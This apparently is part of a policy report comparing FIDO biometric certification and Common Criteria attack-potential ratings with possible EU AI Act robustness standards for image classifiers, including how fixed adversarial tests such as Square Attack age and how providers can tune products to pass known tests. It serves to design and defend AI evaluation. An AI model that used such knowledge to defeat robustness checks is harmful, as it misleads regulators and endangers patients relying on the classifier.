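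FIDO groups attacks into levels by the effort they require. A Level A attack, such as showing a printed photograph, takes less than a day and requires no special skill. Level B attacks, which include paper masks and videos of the victim, take up to a week and require some proficiency and specialised equipment. Level C attacks, such as silicone masks and sophisticated deepfakes, require expertise, and the certification test does not include them.

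*ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, from the testing laboratory iBeta, describes a harder test to the ISO standard that typically includes silicone, latex or resin masks. Materials may cost up to $300 per species (type of attack instrument), and at most 1% of attacks may succeed. Because tests to the standard differ, a buyer learns little from "Tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" without also knowing the species and the pass mark.

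FIDO also requires the laboratory to give the vendor the recipes for its fakes well before the test. The vendor can then prepare for those exact fakes, so a pass is weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones. The equivalent in an AI robustness test would be giving the developer the attack code and settings in advance.

### How FIDO keeps its certificates current

FIDO revises the test as attacks and defences change. A draft from January 2018 required attack success rates below 20% for most species and below 50% for all of them. Version 2.0 lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, and a later version added the easier 15% level. In 2023 FIDO added deepfake videos to Levels A and B.

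Under the FIDO Alliance (2024) certification policy, vendors can normally keep using the old version of the rules for six months after a new one appears. In an emergency, such as a widespread new threat, FIDO can end the old version immediately. This stops new certificates from being issued under it but does not in itself cancel existing ones.

A FIDO certificate for remote face verification lasts three years, with a six-month grace period to complete a new certification. FIDO's policy lists no expiry date for biometric components. If someone finds a software vulnerability in a certified face-verification product, the vendor has to submit an analysis of its impact. FIDO then decides whether the product needs a partial or full recertification.

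FIDO can also suspend a certificate, normally with at least 30 days' notice, and revoke it after 180 days of suspension. It removes a suspended product from its public list but does not announce the suspension. Its operational reports give totals without naming products, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many certified readers later proved vulnerable.

FIDO Alliance (2019) requires laboratories to be independent of the vendor and to comply with ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Evaluators must pass a knowledge test, and laboratories must renew their accreditation every three years. A laboratory that finds a vulnerability must try to notify FIDO and the vendor within 48 hours.

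To keep results comparable, FIDO's staff approve the test plans and check that different laboratories use roughly equivalent fakes. FIDO can require a laboratory to take a proficiency assessment at any time. The rules do not describe a regular exercise in which every laboratory tests the same product, which would show more directly whether the laboratories' results agree.

### Common Criteria and attacker strength

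Common Criteria is an international method for evaluating the security of IT products, such as smartcards and payment terminals. EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on it, uses a scale of attacker strength, called attack potential, instead of a maximum attack success rate.

Evaluators look for weaknesses in the product, try to exploit them and rate the effort each attack takes. FIDO Alliance lists the factors, with grades from a project that adapted the method to biometrics:

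- *Time:* up to a day, up to a week, up to a month, or longer.
- *Expertise:* layman, proficient, expert, or several experts.
- *Knowledge of the product:* public, restricted, sensitive or critical information.
- *Opportunity:* easy, moderate or difficult access to the product.
- *Equipment:* standard, specialised or custom-made.

For biometric products, evaluators also grade a sixth factor, how hard it is to get the victim's face, fingerprint or other characteristic. They convert the grades into points and add them up. They grade the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it once it is known.

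The scheme has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Article 4 of the EUCC regulation, reproduced by Glama, labels certificates at the first two levels "substantial" and those at the other three "high". CENELEC's *prEN 50764* (2026), a draft standard for smartcards and similar devices, matches level 4 to attackers of moderate strength and level 5 to those of high strength.

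A product can therefore pass even if the laboratory breaks it. If the only successful attack needs several experts, months of work and custom-made equipment, the attack's rating may be above the level the vendor wants to certify. The certificate is then still accurate, because it covers resistance only to weaker attackers. The product would fail if a proficient student could break it in a weekend.

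The certificate also depends on how the customer uses the product. The regulation, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2025), defines the AVA_VAN level by the product's resistance to exploitation in its "operational environment". An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires the public certification report to include the level, the tested configuration, assumptions about installation and use, and any relevant threats that the product does not counter.

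### Updating EUCC ratings and certificates

Smartcard evaluators follow *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, with contributions from two expert groups. ENISA says the guidance is meant to express the "total effort required to mount a successful attack". Version 2 is dated February 2025 but became part of the scheme only at the end of December, when the Commission's amendment took effect. Evaluations already under way could continue with the earlier version.

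The scheme also sets accreditation rules for laboratories, with extra minimum requirements for those that test smartcards. Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates undergo peer assessment at least every five years. Certificates normally last up to five years.

A new attack can prompt a reassessment even if the product hasn't changed. According to the European Commission, if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

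A minor change to a certified product needs only a maintenance report, but a major one requires re-evaluation. The Commission lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as a major change because the fix could weaken something else. The same reasoning applies to AI, since retraining the X-ray classifier to stop a new attack would make earlier test results unreliable.

### Certified products that later failed

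Common Criteria certificates have not prevented serious failures. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues described a flaw in a software library used in Infineon security chips, some of which had Common Criteria certificates. The library generated weak encryption keys, so an attacker could calculate the secret key from the public one without touching the device. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

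Thomas Roche found another flaw in Infineon's software and described it in *EUCLEAK* (2024). Roche recovered a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, by measuring the device's electromagnetic signals. The flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

Roche's attack needs laboratory equipment and physical access to each device, so an attacker can't easily use it on thousands of people. The 2017 attack, which is the closer precedent for attacks on AI models, takes a lot of computing, but anyone with the method and a public key can run it from anywhere.

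### Comparing these schemes with tests of AI models

A laboratory cannot test every possible fake finger or every altered image, but it can list the methods used to make them. A robustness test could therefore use Square Attack or a transfer attack as a fingerprint test uses a species of fake. However, attackers adapt software attacks quickly, as Nasr and colleagues did against language-model defences. FIDO's four tailored species allow for some adaptation, but within a fixed set of tests.

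Pricing is a bigger problem. The Common Criteria factors can be applied to an invented attack on the X-ray classifier, first by the person who develops it and then by someone who downloads the finished program:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Using the published program |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks | Less than a day |
| Expertise | Expert | Layman |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted description of the defence | Public |
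| Opportunity | Customer account, hundreds of thousands of queries | Customer account, up to 1,000 queries per image |
| Equipment | Standard computer | Standard computer |

A certificate based on the middle column could be out of date on the day the attack program is released. Publishing a recipe for fake fingers also helps other attackers, but each of them still has to get a victim's fingerprint, make a copy and reach the fingerprint scanner. A rating for an AI model should therefore assume that attack code will spread, and give most weight to the effort of using it.

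Attackers can also repeat digital attempts much faster. A FIDO transaction can take up to 30 seconds and needs someone to hold up the fake. At ten queries per second, software can make 1,000 attempts on an X-ray in less than two minutes and use each returned score to adjust the next attempt.

One advantage of AI services is that a provider can update an online model for all its customers at once, whereas YubiKey owners can't update the key's built-in software. But rapid updates would be hard to reconcile with a certificate that requires re-evaluation after each major change.

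Common Criteria evaluation can be combined with statistical testing. According to the contents list of ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020), testers of biometric systems first apply minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. They then try variations of the fakes and rate any vulnerabilities by attack potential. For the X-ray classifier, testers would measure the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on a random sample, then run an adaptive attack with a stated limit on effort.

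### Moves towards digital attacks and AI

Biometric schemes are starting to test injection attacks, which are much closer to adversarial examples. In these attacks, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a digital image or video directly into the system. FIDO's current rules require only that the vendor document its protections and that the laboratory check the documents. The rules mention laboratory penetration tests as a possible future addition.

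Europe has a technical specification for testing biometric injection attack detection, CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that Unissey was the first to confirm compliance, in late 2024. The international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, was then a working draft. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that the people writing it disagree over method. Biometrics experts estimate how often attacks succeed, while security experts ask whether the attacker got in. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved* reports that injection attacks have become the industry's main fear in 2026, whereas defences against physical fakes are fairly mature.

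These tests cover the AI models inside biometric products, but EUCC has no ready-made category for AI models in general. The Commission's December 2025 list of recommended protection profiles, which are standard sets of security requirements, includes none for AI models. The listed profiles cover products such as passports, payment terminals and tachographs.

Under the AI Act, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme would count as evidence for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. The same problem arises under the Cyber Resilience Act. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025) warns that an EUCC evaluation may cover only part of a product, and that the manufacturer has to close any gap before claiming a presumption of conformity. If the X-ray software ran on a scanner with a certified security chip, the certificate could show that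 the chip protects its secret keys, but the classifier could still mislabel an altered X-ray.

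## Choosing and maintaining a robustness standard

FIDO certifies biometric products against fixed pass marks, and Common Criteria evaluators rate the effort an attack takes. The people drafting a European robustness standard could borrow either approach or leave most choices to providers.

### A fixed test or a documented process

A prescriptive standard specifies the test and the pass mark. For the X-ray classifier, it could require Square Attack on 400 random images, with 1,000 queries each and a perturbation limit of 4/255, and allow at most 12 successful attacks. A process standard would require the provider to identify likely attacks, choose suitable tests, set a pass mark and give written reasons.

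A fixed test makes products comparable and stops providers from picking a convenient attack. Under a process standard, the provider of a network that resists SignFlip but not Square Attack could run only SignFlip and give a plausible reason for the choice.

But developers can train for a test they know. The X-ray company could add noise to its scores until Square Attack fails, although a transfer attack might still break the classifier. Under a process standard, an assessor could ask why the company did not try a transfer attack. That safeguard requires a skilled assessor, but most Annex III systems have no outside assessor to challenge the provider's reasons.

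The European Commission's criteria for AI standards favour fixed tests. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman how it will review these standards before citing them. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the provider's competence or resources. A robustness standard that required only a documented process would probably have difficulty meeting these criteria. When the Commission applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

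A standard can also combine the two approaches. It could fix a minimum set of attacks and limits, which providers may tighten but not loosen, and add an adaptive attack that the tester designs and explains. The fixed attacks would keep results comparable, while the adaptive attack would catch products tuned to pass the fixed ones. But the adaptive attack would be expensive, and its results would depend on the tester.

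### One standard or one for each sector

CEN-CENELEC is mainly writing horizontal standards, which apply to high-risk systems in every sector. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that these can give enough guidance on robustness. They note that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, wants a small number of horizontal requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, a combination they consider hardly feasible. The Commission is more flexible in its formal request, where it allows specifications for particular domains and expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options.

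Their alternative has several layers:

- *A horizontal standard* sets shared terms, principles and minimum evidence.
- *Domain standards* list the changes that systems in a field may face, with their causes and possible remedies. The list depends on the use, the data and the type of model.
- *A repository*, which the standards organisations maintain, links those risks to current tests and benchmarks. Providers can propose methods and share experience. It also covers regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise tests of new systems.

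For the X-ray company, the horizontal standard could define the attack success rate. A medical imaging standard could explain when a limit on pixel changes preserves the diagnosis, and the repository could name a reliable version of Square Attack with its settings. When a better attack appeared, the organisations could update the repository without revising the standards.

The legal effect of such updates is a weak point. Providers' proposals would be only informative until an official update. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it, so a new repository entry would presumably not change what a provider must do to keep that presumption. The framework also sets no thresholds, so each domain committee would have to choose its own.

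Maintenance is another difficulty. Tamponi and colleagues mention the OECD's catalogue of AI tools and metrics as a reference for the repository, but they say it is out of date. Submissions would need checking, especially because providers have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass, and someone would have to pay for that. Domain standards would add work for a committee that is already late with the horizontal ones.

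Dividing the technical part by type of data would require fewer documents. Attacks on X-rays and on road-sign photographs use similar methods, even though the acceptable failure rates differ. CEN-CENELEC's work programme already includes separate specifications for computer vision and language processing, according to Tamponi and colleagues.

### Who sets the perturbation budget and the failure rate

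Experiments can help set the perturbation budget, but they can't settle the tolerated failure rate, which is a judgement about acceptable harm. Providers know their products best, but they benefit from a small budget and a high tolerated failure rate. A standards committee can set the same numbers for everyone, although some of its members work for companies that will have to meet them. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, questions whether standards bodies have the expertise and legitimacy for decisions that affect fundamental rights. At a March 2026 hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that an accountable body should write these standards, as the US Access Board does for accessibility.

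The European Commission could set the numbers itself in common specifications. In February 2026 it was not planning any such specifications for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows EU law and meets the legal requirements. A 5% failure rate looks like technical content, so a standards committee could end up deciding how many misread X-rays are acceptable.

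A committee could instead specify the method for choosing a perturbation budget and let a public authority in the sector set the acceptable failure rate. This would suit medical devices, which already have specialised authorities, better than recruitment software.

### Who takes part

JTC 21 is the committee responsible for the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies (54) or consultancies (24), and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025).

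The European Commission cites a different result. In a survey that began in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figures could differ because of who answered the survey or how it classified consultants. Outsiders can't easily check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Even with a login, users can see only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what experts can reveal about one another's affiliations.

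The Commission defends industry's strong role by arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It also argues that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee would exclude AI providers. These are good reasons to involve companies in designing attack tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide how often an attack may succeed.

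Participating in standardisation takes time and money, which favours large companies. The EU funds some representation of other groups. Across all areas of standardisation, it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards, the EU-funded organisation for small businesses, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. Its *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other organisations, still calls for stronger representation of smaller companies.

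### What the public can see

Standards bodies traditionally sell their standards. In its March 2024 Public.Resource.Org judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in favour of two organisations that had asked the Commission for the text of several harmonised standards. It held that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have since endorsed letting people read standards for free, but want to keep their copyright.

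The European Commission interprets the judgment as applying to a standard only after the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. It argues that the text has no legal effect until then, and that releasing drafts or minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On this reading, people can now request EN 18286, the quality management standard, but not the full text of the draft cybersecurity standard with its acceptance criteria. Anyone may review a draft and comment during the public enquiry, but the committee's minutes, which might show why it chose a particular pass mark, remain confidential.

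In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the regulation would create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law, and add duties on transparency and participation. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve it.

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy in the AI committee. In April 2026, Ombudsman Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has the legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) dates the decision 25 November, and the Ombudsman announced it two days later.

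The Ombudsman found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, but her decision doesn't force the committee to open its files.

### The faster procedure of October 2025

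CEN and CENELEC shortened their process in mid-October 2025 because of delays. They decided that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups then receive each draft for information and final comments, and it goes to public enquiry as usual. If the enquiry result is positive, the bodies skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

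This is a particular problem for attack tests. Suppose a laboratory points out during the enquiry that the attack named in the draft fails whenever a service rounds its scores. If enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, the flawed test stays in the first version. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would bring back the delay.

CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and argue that the enquiry keeps the process open. In *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation accepts the need for timely standards but warns that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. ANEC was commenting on reform of the general law, but its warning applies here too.

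Waiting also has a drawback, because providers without a standard have to choose their own tests. The bodies wanted the standards by the end of 2026, but the robustness standard is set to miss that target. Leaving a correction for the next version could let vulnerable products onto the market if the correction is to a test that decides which products pass, though it might do little harm in a document about record-keeping.

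### How a fixed attack suite ages

Passing a robustness test becomes weaker evidence over time, even if the product never changes, because researchers find better attacks, developers learn to pass the known ones, and published code makes attacks easier to use. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. The Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average to develop, and its proposal aims to reduce that to four. A standard built around AutoAttack, which came out in 2020, would have appeared in 2026 if drafters had started that year and taken the average time.

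Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists slow adaptation to fast-moving technology, particularly software, among the problems of the current system. Several remedies are available, and each deals with a different cause of ageing:

| Remedy | Helps against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test images | Tuning to a public test set | Requires an outside tester |
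| Scheduled revision of the standard | Gradual improvement in attacks | Slow response to a sudden advance |
| Expiry dates for certificates | Products that passed an old test | Leaves long gaps between tests |
| Retest after a model change | Updates that weaken robustness | Can delay security fixes |
| Retest after a new attack | Sudden advances | Someone has to decide which attacks count |

Secret tests seem to conflict with the Commission's demand for reproducible ones. The 2024 judgment would also give the public access to any images printed in a cited standard. To avoid both problems, the standard could describe how a laboratory draws fresh images, and the laboratory could keep those images secret but let a second laboratory repeat the test in a dispute. This wouldn't work for a provider that assesses itself, because it would see the images. The laboratory would also have to replace the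 images regularly, because providers could gradually learn from repeated submissions how to pass.

Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for up to five years for regulated products and up to four years for Annex III systems. If a strong new attack appears at a random point in a five-year term, the certificate will have two and a half years left on average. Shorter terms would shorten this period but require more tests.

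Under Article 43, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If every routine update required a full attack test, a provider might put off a security fix. A standard could require a full test after major retraining and a lighter check after small updates. In the lighter check, the tester would resend the altered images that worked before and attack a small sample of new images. The old images are useful mainly for showing that a weakness remains. If they no longer work, retraining may have moved the weakness to other images.

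A new attack does not modify the system, so it does not trigger a new assessment under Article 43. The standard would need its own rule for retesting. For example, a panel could run each promising attack on a few reference classifiers and order retests only if the attack caused them to misclassify twice as many images as the standard suite did within the same budgets. This would spare providers a retest after every new paper, but it could miss an attack that works only against one company's defence.

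### Costs for small providers and for accuracy

An attack test costs about the same however many licences a company sells. A €50,000 test would add €25 per licence for a company that sells 2,000 and €2,500 for one that sells 20. Frequent retesting would widen the difference. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 delay only postponed the problem.

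A process standard is not necessarily cheaper for small companies. They avoid irrelevant tests but have to design and defend their own, which may require a specialist. A fixed test with free, validated software would give them a clear target. Public laboratories could lower the cost further, and so could sandboxes that provide data and testing facilities.

A strict pass mark can also make a product less accurate on unaltered inputs. Suppose the X-ray software analyzes 100,000 images a year, of which an attacker has altered 100. Retraining lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 5% but adds two percentage points to the error rate on unaltered images. It would prevent 35 successful attacks and cause about 2,000 extra errors on unaltered images. The average accuracy loss in Bunzel's comparison of defended networks was much larger than two percentage points.

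The retraining would reduce the total number of errors only if attackers had altered more than about 5% of the images. A successful attack may do more harm than an ordinary mistake, and attacks may become more common once a method is public. Even so, the trade-off is another reason to require a minimum accuracy on unaltered images. A standard should also give credit for filters and human review, which can stop some attacks without retraining the classifier.

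### When a system with a presumption of conformity turns out to be breakable

Suppose the X-ray company passes the test in a cited standard. Three months later, a researcher publishes an attack that stays within the test's limits and makes the model fail on 40% of the images. The company has still followed the standard, so it keeps its presumption of conformity.

An authority can use the new attack to rebut the presumption of conformity, but the company will answer that the standard's test defines the "appropriate" level of robustness. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, authorities can also require action against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

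Correcting the standard itself takes a different procedure. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The European Commission explains that it then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The researcher can't start this procedure. Withdrawal would also affect every provider that relied on the standard, including those with strong products.

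Drafters could reduce the problem by writing the standard to require providers to respond to new attacks. A provider that ignored a published attack on its product would then be violating the standard and would lose the presumption of conformity. The standard would need to specify clearly what triggers this duty, or providers would have to investigate every doubtful claim.

### Four possible roles for black-box results

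A standard could use black-box tests for screening, to decide which products need closer examination. At ten queries per second, an authority could send 500 queries for each of 100 images in less than an hour and a half, without the provider's help. It could check many products that nobody else has tested. But a service that hides its scores would look safer than one that reveals them, so screening could direct attention to the wrong products. An authority short of staff might also start treating products that pass the screen as approved.

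An assessor can easily recheck black-box results offered as grounds for refusing a product, so independent researchers could contribute evidence. However, refusing a product for a single adversarial example would exclude nearly every image classifier, so the standard would have to state a failure rate and the attacker's limits. Well-known products would also attract more attacks than obscure ones, and providers might respond by shutting researchers out. To treat products equally, the assessor should repeat a reported attack on a random sample before refusing a product.

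Black-box results could also be *one of several requirements for passing*, alongside white-box tests, proofs where available, and evidence about monitoring. The black-box test would cover the product with its safeguards, and the white-box test would cover the model behind them. This is the most informative option, but it costs the most and requires access that the AI Act treats as a last resort. It also needs a rule for combining the evidence. Each part should have its own minimum, because the black-box test would have little effect if a provider could make up for a poor result with good documentation.

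The most permissive choice is to accept a black-box test as sufficient proof of compliance. This would be relatively cheap, protect trade secrets and give small companies a clear target. Biometric schemes already work in a similar way. The test also fits the threat if real attackers can only send queries. But it rewards providers for hiding the signals that an attack needs, and the result could become worthless if someone stole the weights or built a good substitute model. The product would then keep its presumption of conformity while the authority gathered evidence against it. A standard that accepts such proof should do so only for uses where a successful attack does little harm, and should require an early expiry date and a retest when a stronger attack appears.
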